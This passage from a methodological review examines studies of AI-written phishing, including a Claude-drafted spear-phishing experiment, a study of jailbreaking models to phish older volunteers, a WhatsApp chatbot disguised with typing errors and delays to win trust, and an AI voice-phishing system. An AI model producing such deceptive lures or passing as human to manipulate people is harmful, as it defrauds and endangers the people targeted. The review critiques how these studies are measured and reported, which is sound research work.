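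The messages also differed in their links and emojis. Most students (71%) wrote a placeholder such as "[URL]" instead of a link, and the researchers replaced it with a shortened link. GPT-4 left a placeholder only once. Ten of the 25 volunteers said shortened links made them wary, so the students' messages may have lost some clicks because of a detail that a real criminal would have dealt with. On the other hand, 66% of GPT-4's messages contained emojis, against 2% of the students', and every volunteer who discussed emojis as a matter of style said they made a message less credible.

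The interviews are probably the most valuable part of the pilot. Accurate personal details made messages more convincing, but wrong ones led volunteers to reject them. One volunteer rejected a message because "there's no Mike at work", and another because she no longer danced. Sato and colleagues' simulated victim had no such memories to check a message against. Urgency worked on some volunteers but alarmed others. Several said their employer would never text them about such a matter, which is an objection to the channel rather than the wording.

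### How the pilot reached the news

The *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* later published the study, according to *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*, a summary by the email security company Paubox. In the published version, the difference is 6.7 percentage points, with an interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 participants. Paubox also points out that nobody in the study clicked on anything.

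Local news reports in September 2026 were less careful. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* told readers that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than for human-written ones. It gave the 28% and 21% as the shares of messages that "fooled people", without mentioning that there were 25 participants or that the difference was not significant. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) attributed nearly the same wording to the university, but explained that participants had ranked the messages. The study had begun about three years earlier, and GPT-4 was long out of date by then, so the study was poor evidence about how AI was affecting scams in 2026.

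Both reports also stated that AI matched or outperformed humans about 80% of the time. This figure comes from a Bayesian analysis, which uses the data to update an initial assumption about the likely size of the effect. Francia and colleagues found an 80.3% probability that GPT-4's messages had higher odds of a stated click than the students'. This is the probability that GPT-4 has any advantage, however small, not the share of cases in which it did better.

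GPT-4's messages had an average rank of 6.41 and the students' 6.58, where 1 is the most convincing. With six messages of each kind per person, these averages imply that a randomly chosen GPT-4 message beat a randomly chosen student message for the same person about 51% of the time, whereas a reader of the news would have expected something close to 80%.

### What a warning does to the answer

People who know that a message belongs to a study may look more closely and get better at telling phishing from harmless mail, or they may just become more willing to call any message phishing. Psychologists can measure these two effects separately using signal detection theory, a framework for analysing decisions under uncertainty.

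The theory assumes that every message arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. The amount varies from message to message along a bell curve, and the curve for phishing lies further up the scale than the curve for harmless mail. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). The reader distrusts every message whose suspicion exceeds some threshold, the criterion, and response bias describes how strict or lenient that threshold is. If H is the share of phishing messages that the reader distrusts and F is the share of harmless messages that the reader distrusts, then

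d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve (z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1). A positive c means that the reader leans towards trusting messages, and a negative c that the reader leans towards distrusting them.

In an invented example, harmless mail arouses an average suspicion of 0, human-written phishing 1.5 and AI-written phishing 1.0, so the AI-written messages are harder to recognise as phishing. On an ordinary day, a reader distrusts only messages above 2.0. When she knows she is in a phishing study, she lowers that threshold to 0.5.

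| Situation | Harmless mail distrusted | Human-written phishing trusted | AI-written phishing trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (threshold 2.0) | 2% | 69% | 84% |
| Known test (threshold 0.5) | 31% | 16% | 31% |

For the human-written phishing, d′ is 1.5 in both rows, while c falls from 1.25 to −0.25. The reader is no better at telling phishing from legitimate mail during the test, but the share of phishing that gets past her drops from 69% to 16%. Taking the 16% as an estimate of ordinary behaviour would make people seem about four times safer than they are. During the test she also distrusts nearly a third of her legitimate mail, which she could hardly keep up at work.

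The test also changes the comparison between AI and human authors. In both rows AI adds 15 percentage points, but the reader trusts AI-written phishing 1.2 times as often as human-written phishing on an ordinary day and 1.9 times as often during the test. A headline that AI "nearly doubles" the success of phishing would be true only of the test. The difference in percentage points is the same in both rows only because of the numbers chosen here. If the test made the reader so strict that she distrusted everything above −0.5, she would trust 2% of the human-written phishing and 7% of the AI-written, a difference of only 5 percentage points.

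A disclosed test can therefore exaggerate or hide the effect of AI, depending on how suspicious people become and which figure the researchers report, so it is not always a cautious estimate.

Some evidence suggests that the task people receive matters this much. Qi and colleagues' trained readers caught about nine in ten of SpearBot's emails when they were looking for phishing, while those who did not know the purpose rated such emails close to neutral. The two groups answered different questions, so we cannot calculate a change in bias from their answers, but the second group is unlikely to have been that much worse at recognising phishing.

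Researchers have to include harmless messages to separate sensitivity from bias, because F is the share of harmless messages that people distrust. All 12 messages in the Brigham Young pilot were phishing, so a volunteer who put the marker near the top of the pile may have been good at recognising phishing or reluctant to click on anything. The marker's position is in effect the criterion, and each volunteer chose it while sitting across from a researcher.

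The rankings do not depend on the marker. A volunteer who becomes warier of every message will move the marker up but has no reason to reorder them. The order is therefore the safer measure for comparing two authors when volunteers know it is a test, and here it showed almost no difference between GPT-4 and the students. Suspicion could still change the order if it made people pay attention to different things, such as links instead of content.

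Believability surveys such as the one in *Engineered Persuasion* have a similar strength. Knowing that the phishing is simulated may lower everyone's ratings, but a comparison between two versions of a message can still be valid if both versions' ratings fall by about the same amount.

### Recognising the author

At the end of the interviews, Francia and colleagues told the volunteers that AI had written at least one of the messages and asked them to mark which ones. The volunteers were right 52% of the time. They attributed 78 of GPT-4's 150 messages to AI and 72 of the students' 150, which gives a d′ of only 0.10. Both news reports gave this result alongside the click figures, so readers could easily take it as more evidence that AI fools people.

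People can fail to recognise who wrote a message without being deceived by it. The volunteers could not tell who had written the messages, yet they said they would not click on about three-quarters of them. A bank customer may also correctly assume that a machine wrote a fraud alert and still follow its link, since banks and delivery companies often send automated texts. To deceive her, the message has to make her believe that it comes from the bank, but she may never think about whether a person or a program wrote it.

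The two kinds of text could be told apart, even though the volunteers scored only 52%. A volunteer who attributed every message with an emoji to AI and every other message to a student would have been right about 82% of the time. Only five of the 25 volunteers mentioned emojis as a clue, and three of those thought emojis suggested a human author. According to Paubox, a classifier in the published study was 88.7% accurate even after the researchers had removed the emojis. The volunteers did not know what to look for, and people who have since read a lot of AI-written text might do better. But recognizing AI-written messages would help them against phishing only if they had some reason to distrust such messages in general, and that distrust makes less sense as more legitimate companies use AI to write theirs.

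Listening tests of cloned voices, in which people hear a recording and say whether it is real or synthetic, need the same care. If listeners call 80% of the clones real and also call 80% of the genuine recordings real, their d′ is 0, so they cannot tell the difference. If they call 95% of the genuine recordings real, d′ is about 0.8, so they can hear some difference, even though the result for the clones is the same. Neither result measures how many people would send money to a caller who sounded like their daughter. That caller would have to pass for one particular person, over a phone line, to someone who was frightened and had not been asked to listen for a fake.

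## What a click rate shows

A simulated phishing campaign records what people actually do, whereas volunteers who sort printed messages can only say what they would do. An employer, or a security company working for it, sends staff harmless imitations of phishing messages and counts how many people click. Employers use the results to judge their training, and several experiments on AI-written phishing use the same method.

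### How a campaign records a click

The campaign software gives each recipient a slightly different link, usually by adding a personal code to a shared web address. When someone opens the link, the server reads the code and logs whose link it was and when it was opened. If the page has a fake login form, the software can also log who filled it in. This gives the submission rate, the share of delivered messages whose recipients entered a password or other data. Clicks on a button for flagging suspicious messages give the reporting rate, the share of recipients who reported the message. Recipients can sometimes recognise the test from the codes, as one employee did in the exercise in *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023).

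The server logs requests for a web page, which software can make as well as a person. Rozema and Davis (2025) warn in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* that security gateways, antivirus programs and browser extensions may open links to check them. Suppose that 4% of people click on one version of an email and 8% on another, and that a scanner opens 5% of all links. The log will show about 8.8% and 12.6%. The second version is still ahead by nearly 4 percentage points, but it no longer looks twice as effective. The distortion is worse if the scanner opens links mainly in messages it finds suspicious, because that adds more false clicks to one version than to the other.

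Researchers can remove implausible activity from click data. *What You See is Not What You Get* dropped 27 users with more than 20 recorded actions and 22 who had clicked from more than one mail program. Such rules catch an automated scanner that generates many actions, but not one that opens each link once.

Accounts that nobody reads, such as those of former staff, lower the click rate. Counting only people who opened the message would correct for this, and the University of Oregon's *UO sees improvement avoiding phishing scams* reports clicks this way (40% of opened messages in early 2022, 19% by spring 2024). But campaigns usually detect opens with a tiny image that the mail program must download, and some programs block such images, so they miss some opens. In the company exercise, 26% of employees clicked, but the image registered an open for only about 6%. Unread accounts matter less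 in a randomised experiment, because they fall about equally into every group and leave the ratio between the click rates much the same.

Some studies report the share of people who clicked at least once, rather than the share of messages that were clicked. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites a university where 44.3% of users clicked on at least one phishing email. This share grows with the number of emails sent. If everyone had an 8% chance of clicking on each monthly message, 49% would have clicked at least once after eight months. Slashdot's *Phishing Training Is Pretty Pointless, Researchers Find* (2025) reports that just over half of the healthcare employees in a trial by Ho and colleagues failed at least once in eight months, but this does not mean that a typical message fooled half of them.

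Employees can also warn each other about a test email. In the company exercise, nine people asked the support team about the email, and the team told them it was a test and asked them not to tell colleagues. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, divided about 1,300 employees of a European holding company into 30 random groups, partly to make such warnings less likely. In an experiment that compares two emails, a warning about the more conspicuous one may also protect people who received the other, which would shrink the difference between the two click rates.

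Click rates also depend on when emails are sent and how long clicks are counted. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails between 10.30 am and 2 pm to get as many clicks as possible. The data for *What You See is Not What You Get* cover only about two days, so they miss anyone who opened the email later. At the holding company, most staff had to take their holidays in July and August, when Tóth and colleagues expected fewer responses. These differences do little harm if both groups get their emails at the same time, but they make it risky to compare click rates from different campaigns.

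### The lure

Even a perfectly recorded click rate depends heavily on the message's cover story. Tóth and colleagues used 31 lures over a year and counted any unsafe action, such as clicking or downloading a file, as a success. The rates ranged from 0% for a parcel notice to 36% for a notification that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a project-tracking program. Both extremes came from lures that went to only one or two of the 30 groups, but among the ten lures that reached at least 18 groups, rates ranged from 0.6% for an encrypted Outlook message to 10.8% for a request to update personal information.

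Other studies found similar differences. For *Got Phished?*, Goel, Williams and Dincelli (2017) sent harmless phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. Students were more susceptible to emails that played on the fear of losing something valuable, such as a course registration, or the hope of gaining something, such as an iPad. In *Phishing in an Academic Community*, 74% of engineering and computing students clicked on an email about Quadmania, a campus festival, but only 22% of another group of such students clicked on the next lure. Across the 95 campaigns and nearly 3 million emails in *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, the median click rate was 12.2% for lures about office matters and 18.6% for lures about IT.

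The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale so that organisations could take the difficulty of a lure into account. Raters first count the cues in an email that might reveal the fraud, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious link. Then they judge premise alignment, which is how well the story fits the recipients' work. An invoice has high alignment for an accounts department and low alignment for a laboratory. The two ratings together give the difficulty of recognising the email as phishing:

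| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

Rozema and Davis applied the scale to simulated phishing at an American financial technology firm, in what they call its first large-scale validation. Each of 12,511 employees received one email, chosen at random from 19 templates that the firm's security staff had rated. Click rates were 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

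Their list of templates casts doubt on that. The "easy" lures had 13 to 17 cues and the "hard" ones 14 to 18, so the hard lures did not have fewer cues. Two lures about attached files had the same number of cues and the same alignment score, but one was labelled easy and the other hard. If the paper's cue scores of 2 and 3 stand for "some" and "many", none of the seven lures labelled hard would be hard on the grid above, while two of those labelled easy would be. The experiment is good evidence that some lures get twice as many clicks as others, but weak evidence that the Phish Scale can predict which ones will.

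If an AI and a person write phishing emails with different lures, comparing their click rates measures the effect of the lure as well as the author. Suppose a language model's email about a performance review gets clicks from 15% of 5,000 employees, and a person's email about a fax gets clicks from 7% of another 5,000. The margin of error on the difference is only about 1.2 percentage points, so the first email clearly worked better. But the difference could come from the author, the subject or both, and sending the same two emails to more people would not show which.

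Researchers could give both authors the same lures to isolate the effect of the writing. They could also let each author choose the lures, and repeat this many times, to include any skill the model has at picking a story, which is useful to a criminal too. Either way, the number of different lures matters as well as the number of recipients.

Rozema and Davis question how useful the Phish Scale will remain for AI-written phishing, since these emails may lack the mistakes that raters count. But having fewer mistakes could be one way AI makes an email more convincing, so an experiment that compares AI-written and human-written emails with the same lure should leave that difference in.

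### From a click to a password

Many people who click a phishing link do not go on to submit a password. Fortra, a company that sells phishing simulations, published a benchmark covering 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns. Of those recipients, 5.42% clicked the link and 1.99% submitted a password, or about 37 submissions for every 100 clicks. The data come from Fortra's own customers, not a random sample of employers.

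The share of people who enter credentials after clicking varies a good deal. *Crave the Data* (Palmer, 2020), an analysis of 1,300 campaigns run through the security company NCC Group, reports a share of 53% overall, 62% in IT services and 42% in financial services. In the company exercise, 26% clicked and 17% entered data, so the share was about 65%.

Ranking groups by clicks can give a different order from ranking them by submitted passwords. In Fortra's data, recipients in the French (France) language group clicked more often than those in the English group (7.37% against 4.66%) but completed forms less often (1.42% against 1.91%). The two groups probably received different campaigns, so these figures are weak evidence of a difference between French and English speakers.

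In Fortra's figures for the gaming industry, 8.20% clicked and 16.39% completed a form. People normally have to click the link to reach the form, so the two percentages probably have different denominators, perhaps because only some campaigns included a form. The overall ratio of 37% may have the same problem.

A click is also ambiguous. Palmer wonders whether some IT staff click knowingly, to see how good the phishing message is. They may then leave the page or type in nonsense, which counts as a submission if the campaign does not check passwords. But a real phishing link may lead to malicious software instead of a login form, so a click can be dangerous even if the person never enters a password.

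Benchmarks from different vendors are hard to compare. The training company KnowBe4 gives a rate of 33.1% for organisations that have not yet used its training, according to *Research finds training can produce huge reductions in phishing success*. *Phish tests reveal human targeted threats evolving*, from Proofpoint, gives an average failure rate of 4.93%. Training may explain part of the gap, but the lures and the definitions of failure probably differ too, and a company that sells training benefits from a high starting figure. An AI-written email with a 20% click rate would look weak against KnowBe4's figure but alarming against Proofpoint's.

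### Why reports matter

A company can survive a few clicks if even one employee reports the message quickly. The security team can then remove it from other inboxes, block the link and reset the passwords of people who have already entered them. The reporting rate and the time to the first report therefore provide information that the click rate doesn't.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested this at a company with more than 56,000 employees. For 15 months, 14,773 of them received simulated phishing emails during their ordinary work and could report suspicious mail with a button. They reported thousands of emails, including some from hundreds of real phishing campaigns that nobody had seen before. Employees reported the simulated emails quickly enough to suggest that the company could detect a new campaign within minutes of its launch.

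Rozema and Davis measure whether employees reported a phishing email before anyone clicked on it by subtracting the time of the first report from the time of the first click. If the result is positive, the security team had a warning before the first click. This happened for 52.9% of the 17 templates that received both clicks and reports. Across the whole study, 10.4% of employees clicked and 9.6% reported, so if clicks and reports had arrived in random order, a report would have come first about 48% of the time. The employees who reported therefore do not seem to have been much faster than those who clicked.

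This measure is very sensitive to automated clicks. A single scanner that opens a link seconds after delivery can move the first click ahead of every report, even if it barely changes the click rate. Some reports also aren't counted because employees phone the help desk instead of using the report button.

A high reporting rate isn't always good either. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that employees had reported. Of these, 34.8% contained no threat and 26.1% were malicious, while most of the rest were simulations or mail of doubtful intent. Each harmless email went to the employee's bin while an outside company checked it, which could delay real work. As in the disclosed tests, people who become suspicious of everything will report more phishing without getting better at recognising it.

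The number of reports per click can rise even when employees report fewer emails. *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes data on 123,692 users from Pistachio, another vendor of simulations. Reports per click rose from 1.3 at three months to 1.8 at twelve. Between the sixth and twelfth months, reports fell by 19%, but the ratio still rose because clicks fell by 27%. The figures for different months came from partly different organisations and users. Fewer clicks can also mean that employees have learned to recognise the vendor's templates.

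People who expect punishment for clicking are also unlikely to report quickly, if at all, according to *Phishing your staff*, guidance from CREST, a British centre for security research.

If a thousand employees receive the same phishing email, one report can protect the other 999. A report may be less useful when a language model has written a different email for each employee, because the security team may not recognise the others from one example unless they share a link or a sender. Two campaigns with the same click rate could therefore do very different amounts of damage.

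### Lessons from training trials

Researchers have mostly used simulated phishing to test whether training works. The large trials found little benefit. Lain and colleagues found that voluntary training after a failed test, if it had any effect, made employees slightly more likely to fall for phishing. According to Slashdot's summary of the trial by Ho and colleagues, the trained groups did 1.7% better than the control group, while about 30% of users clicked on a lure about holiday policy.

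In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 462 people in the untrained group, the trial could have missed an improvement of about two percentage points. The gap in click rates between easy and hard lures was four times as large. A company that sent a hard lure before training and an easy one afterwards could see its click rate fall from 15% to 7% even if the training had no effect.

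Testing the same people repeatedly creates a further problem, which Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to solve in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*. They analysed 17 campaigns at an American university, with 192,840 emails to 19,341 employees. Anyone who clicked immediately saw a training page. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. This difference alone doesn't establish that clicking, or the training page, made people more likely to click again.

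Employees who click on one email can be more likely to click on the next even if the first email had no effect on them. In a hypothetical workforce, half the employees click on 5% of all emails and the other half on 25%, and these rates never change. Most of those who click on the first email come from the 25% half, so 21.7% of first-email clickers will click on the next one, compared with 13.8% of those who did not click on the first. The gap of nearly 8 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in click rates between the two halves.

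To separate the two explanations, Hydari and colleagues used one statistical method to adjust for lasting differences between employees and another to adjust for their earlier clicks, reports and training. The estimated effect of a click and its training page was 1.4 percentage points with the first method alone and 7.1 points with both. They treat these as plausible lower and upper bounds, since no adjustment can capture every difference between people. A more familiar method, which compares employees only with themselves, gave an effect of −8.8 points, which they attribute to a known bias in short series of observations.

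The effect was also larger when the emails were more similar. In the combined analysis, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 percentage points if the two shared no persuasive cues, such as urgency or authority, and by 11.1 points if they shared all of them. If an experiment sent human-written phishing emails in March and AI-written ones in April, the April click rate would therefore also reflect the after-effects of the March emails. Researchers can avoid this by sending each person only one email, or by sending both kinds in random order.

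### When a difference in clicks is informative

Despite these problems, clicks have advantages over the other measures. They are observed behaviour from people who are busy with something else and usually not thinking about phishing. They are easy to record because the software that sends the emails also counts them. Clicks are also about the furthest a study can go under most ethics rules, since collecting working passwords would put participants at risk.

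Clicks are also more common than submissions, so an experiment that measures clicks needs fewer people. Suppose AI raises either rate by half from Fortra's averages. Researchers would need about 1,300 recipients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in clicks, from 5.42% to 8.13%, and about 3,800 for the same chance of detecting the rise in submissions, from 1.99% to 2.99%.

Comparing emails within one campaign avoids many of the problems with benchmarks. If researchers randomly assign employees to receive AI-written or human-written emails and send both at the same time, the groups should contain similar shares of careless people, accounts nobody reads and staff on holiday. The lures, links and senders have to match, as they do in a fair filter test, and the login page has to match as well. Researchers also need to check for automated clicks, because random assignment does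 not stop a scanner from treating the texts differently.

Under those conditions, a clear difference in click rates is good evidence that one kind of message gets more people to act. The message with more clicks would probably also lead to more stolen passwords. If AI raised clicks by half, the share of clickers who submitted a password would have to fall by a third to cancel the gain. That share differed by more than this between some sectors in Palmer's data, but in an experiment both groups would come from the same workforce and see the same login page. The share could still fall, for instance if the AI-written emails attracted more people who were merely curious, so recording submissions is worthwhile even when the experiment is too small to compare them precisely.

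## Experiments on volunteers who did not know the purpose

To learn what people do when they are not looking for phishing, researchers can hide the purpose of the study. Volunteers agree to take part in research on, say, marketing emails, and the researchers then send them imitation phishing. Afterwards, the researchers debrief the volunteers, explaining the study's real purpose and how they misled them. An ethics board normally has to approve the deception beforehand.

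Volunteers who are given a cover story still know that they are in a study, and they have agreed to be contacted by researchers. The wording of the cover story can also make them more or less cautious. Someone who expects marketing emails has a reason to open an unfamiliar message and follow its link, while someone who has joined a "behavioural study on emails" may wonder which behaviour is being studied and take more care. These effects do little harm to a comparison between two groups if they influence both equally, but they make it hard to infer from either group's result how people would behave in ordinary life.

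### Four kinds of email

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers with flyers around university campuses and messages to university email groups, offering a $5 gift card or a donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and were told to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups and sent them imitation phishing emails with links to a survey.

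For the two AI groups, a software tool searched the web using the affiliation and field each volunteer had supplied, then compiled a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email tailored to that person's projects and interests. In one of these groups, two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the email went out. They edited the text of 48% of the emails, usually changing no more than a few words.

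| Email | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

(The paper states the count only for the experts' email. The other counts follow from its percentages.)

The intervals show which underlying click rates are reasonably compatible with so few observations. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

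[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The paper concludes that the AI emails performed "on par" with those of human experts. The observed click rates are almost identical, but the 95% interval for the difference extends about 26 percentage points in either direction. The true click rate could be 40% for the AI emails and 65% for the experts' emails, or the reverse. The experiment is too small to provide good evidence that there is no difference.

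The advantage over ordinary phishing is much better supported, at 42 percentage points with an interval from 17 to 61. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and with about 25 people per group they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly 35 points. Showing that two authors are equally good takes far more people. If the true rates were both 54%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than 10 points.

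The experiment tested only one email by "human experts", which the researchers wrote themselves and sent to all 24 recipients. It appeared to come from an eminent researcher at a top university and offered a place on a cross-disciplinary project, with a deadline and few places left. That offer suited a group of students and academics very well. Another expert's email might have done much better or much worse, so adding recipients would not show how well expert-written emails work in general.

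The AI emails were also more personalised, referring to people's own projects, while the experts' email relied on a general interest in research. This may be a realistic comparison, since an expert takes far longer than a machine to write a separate email for every target. But the comparison does not show which would write the more convincing email from the same facts.

The tie is fragile because 11 of the 24 expert emails had a formatting mistake that extended the link over the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues rightly say that this difference could be chance. But if they had excluded the faulty emails, the click rates would have been 54% for the AI and 38% for the experts, and they would probably have described the result differently.

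The cover story may have affected the groups unequally too. Volunteers had signed up for targeted marketing, and an email about their own field looked more like that than the ordinary phishing email did, which was a general invitation to a research workshop. In a survey afterwards, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups said that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the ordinary group. Some of the 42-point advantage could therefore come from people's willingness to click on relevant emails they were expecting. A fifth group that received honest marketing emails with the same personal details would have helped measure this.

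The models date from 2024, so the click rates cannot show how current ones would perform. In an earlier experiment on 112 people by some of the same researchers, emails that humans wrote by hand got more clicks than GPT-4's. To measure progress since then, Heiding and colleagues judged how many AI emails needed no changes, and the share was 25% for the older emails and 71% for the new ones. All the percentages for the older emails are multiples of 25, so the comparison may rest on as few as four older emails. The researchers were also grading the output of their own tool.

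### From three clicks to a headline

Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report, published in October 2025, covers trends from July 2024 to June 2025 (Microsoft, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, 2025). In its material on the report, Microsoft puts the click rate for AI-automated phishing emails at 54%, 4.5 times the 12% for "standard attempts". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* adds that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

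All three figures match those that Heiding and colleagues had first posted in 2024, so the figures almost certainly come from that experiment and not from Microsoft's own records of attacks. A reader could easily assume otherwise, because Microsoft runs one of the world's largest email services and the report covers a year of real threats.

The "standard attempts" were a single email, adapted from spam, that 26 people received and three clicked on. The ratio of 4.5 would have fallen to 3.5 with one more click and risen to 7 with one fewer. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 14. The 50-fold gain in profit comes from an economic model rather than observed profits, and Heiding and colleagues had to guess how often a click leads to a payment. They found no credible figures for phishing, so they used the rates at which legitimate companies turn clicks into sales, from 0.6% to 7.9%.

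The human experts' email did as well as the AI's, so the 4.5x in PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* reflects the difference between a tailored email and a crude one. The full headline instead compares AI phishing with "human ones".

### Older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. They recruited the volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club for a behavioural study on emails. Each volunteer received one to three emails, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the study.

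Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers (95% interval 6–18%) but only 4.5% of the 268 emails. The paper describes these people as "compromised", though they only opened a link. Even someone who falls for such messages may not lose money. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that his bank had recently saved him from a real phishing scam by refusing the payment.

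The experiment did not include human-written phishing for comparison, so the 11% cannot show uplift. It also doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than the university volunteers, 54% of whom clicked on AI emails, because the two studies used different messages and cover stories. The free-coffee offer had much less personal detail. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their cover story made people more cautious, because volunteers knew the study was about emails and got several within a few days.

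Comparisons between the models are not much more reliable, because there were so few clicks. Emails by Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 messages, those by xAI's Grok got 3 from 83, and those by DeepSeek and GPT got none from 40 and 33. The emails also used different templates, so one model's emails could have got more clicks because the offer in them was more appealing. The study is reasonable evidence that some older people who are comfortable with computers will click on AI-written phishing, but the same is probably true of human-written phishing.

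### Seven days of conversation

A romance scammer has to keep someone's trust for weeks, which an experiment with a single email cannot test. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, who also interviewed scam workers, simulated this stage of the fraud over seven days in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). They recruited 36 volunteers from one university's community and its wider networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Four took part in a pilot, and ten of the other 32 withdrew, leaving 22.

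Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners and believed that both were human. One was a person recruited from the university. The other was a language-model agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The partners were allowed to build a friendship but not a romance.

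The researchers wrote software that delayed the model's replies, broke them into short messages and added small typing errors, because instant, flawless paragraphs would have revealed the model. The software could also restart a conversation after a long silence, unless the volunteer had said goodnight. The model followed a daily agenda for developing the friendship, from small talk on the first day to a feigned illness on the fourth. The human partners had six hours of training and followed a similar plan based on the playbooks of real scammers.

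On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers, 10 (46%) complied when the model asked and 4 (18%) when the human partner did.

Every volunteer had both kinds of partner, so the difference cannot come from one group being more trusting than the other, which is a considerable strength in so small a study. Volunteers also gave the model higher scores on a trust questionnaire (p = 0.007). That p-value appears in the same sentence of the abstract as the 46% and 18% figures, but it applies only to the trust scores.

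Whether the difference in installations is statistically significant depends on how many people installed both apps. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results, counts only people who installed one app but not the other. If all four people who installed the app for the human also installed the one for the model, six people installed only the model's app, none installed only the human's, and p is 0.03. If nobody installed both, the counts are 10 for the model and 4 for the human, and p is 0.18. If fewer than four people installed both, p is above the conventional limit of 0.05.

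The ten withdrawals add to the doubt. Gressel and colleagues attribute them to lack of time or interest, which they call unrelated to the study. But the week of conversation may well have contributed to the loss of interest. A volunteer who found the model tiresome or odd could have left, and would then not be counted among those who refused its request. If all ten would have refused both partners, the rates become 31% and 13%, and the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to 19. The ten could in principle have reversed the result, though nothing suggests that they would have.

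The two partners also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The model was instructed to mention on day five that it was helping a friend improve the productivity app, so by day seven the request was a favour to someone the volunteer had already heard about. Some people would presumably rather try a productivity app than a puzzle app, whoever recommends it. Randomly swapping the apps between the partners would have kept that preference from biasing the comparison, at no extra cost.

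The human partners worked for the study as part of their regular duties. The paper acknowledges that they lacked the months of practice and the desperation of people whom criminals force to run scams, so real scammers would probably do better than the partners' 18%. That would make the model's advantage look larger than it is. Volunteers also sent 70–80% of their messages to the model rather than the human. The model's ability to keep replying without tiring would help a fraudster, and it could explain the result even if the model was no better at choosing its words.

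Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. Volunteers who installed the app were therefore doing a favour for someone a university had vouched for, whereas a scam victim is dealing with a stranger.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, which can make people think they knew all along but does not explain why nearly all of them chose correctly. The volunteers must have noticed differences between the partners and found innocent explanations for them. One volunteer had asked her partner whether he was using AI, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

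Later accounts of the result left out most of these qualifications. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, calls it "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators" and gives the two percentages in the abstract without the number of volunteers. The phrase "human operators" comes from the original paper, but readers of an article about fraud will probably take it to mean professional criminals. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, an article for Accounting Today, put "2.5x more effective" in the headline. The 2.5 is the ratio of ten people to four. The article also described the app as "sketchy", but the app was safe and came from an official app store, though few people had downloaded it.

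### A machine on the phone

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested voice phishing, or "vishing". Their system, ViKing, could hold a telephone conversation without human help. It connected GPT-4 Turbo to software that turned the other person's speech into text and the model's answers into a synthetic voice.

The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and chose only those who had agreed in advance to studies involving deception. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company, with a sheet of company information to consult, and took three calls. Two callers were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. The third tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all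 made up. Participants did not know that the callers were machines or that one of them was hostile.

In all, 124 people (52%) gave the hostile caller what it wanted. The rate depended heavily on the instructions, which became stricter from one group of 60 to the next:

| Instructions to the secretary | Gave up the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not disclose confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
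| The same, with examples of such information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Be careful, because the company has already suffered phone scams | 20 of 60 (33%) |

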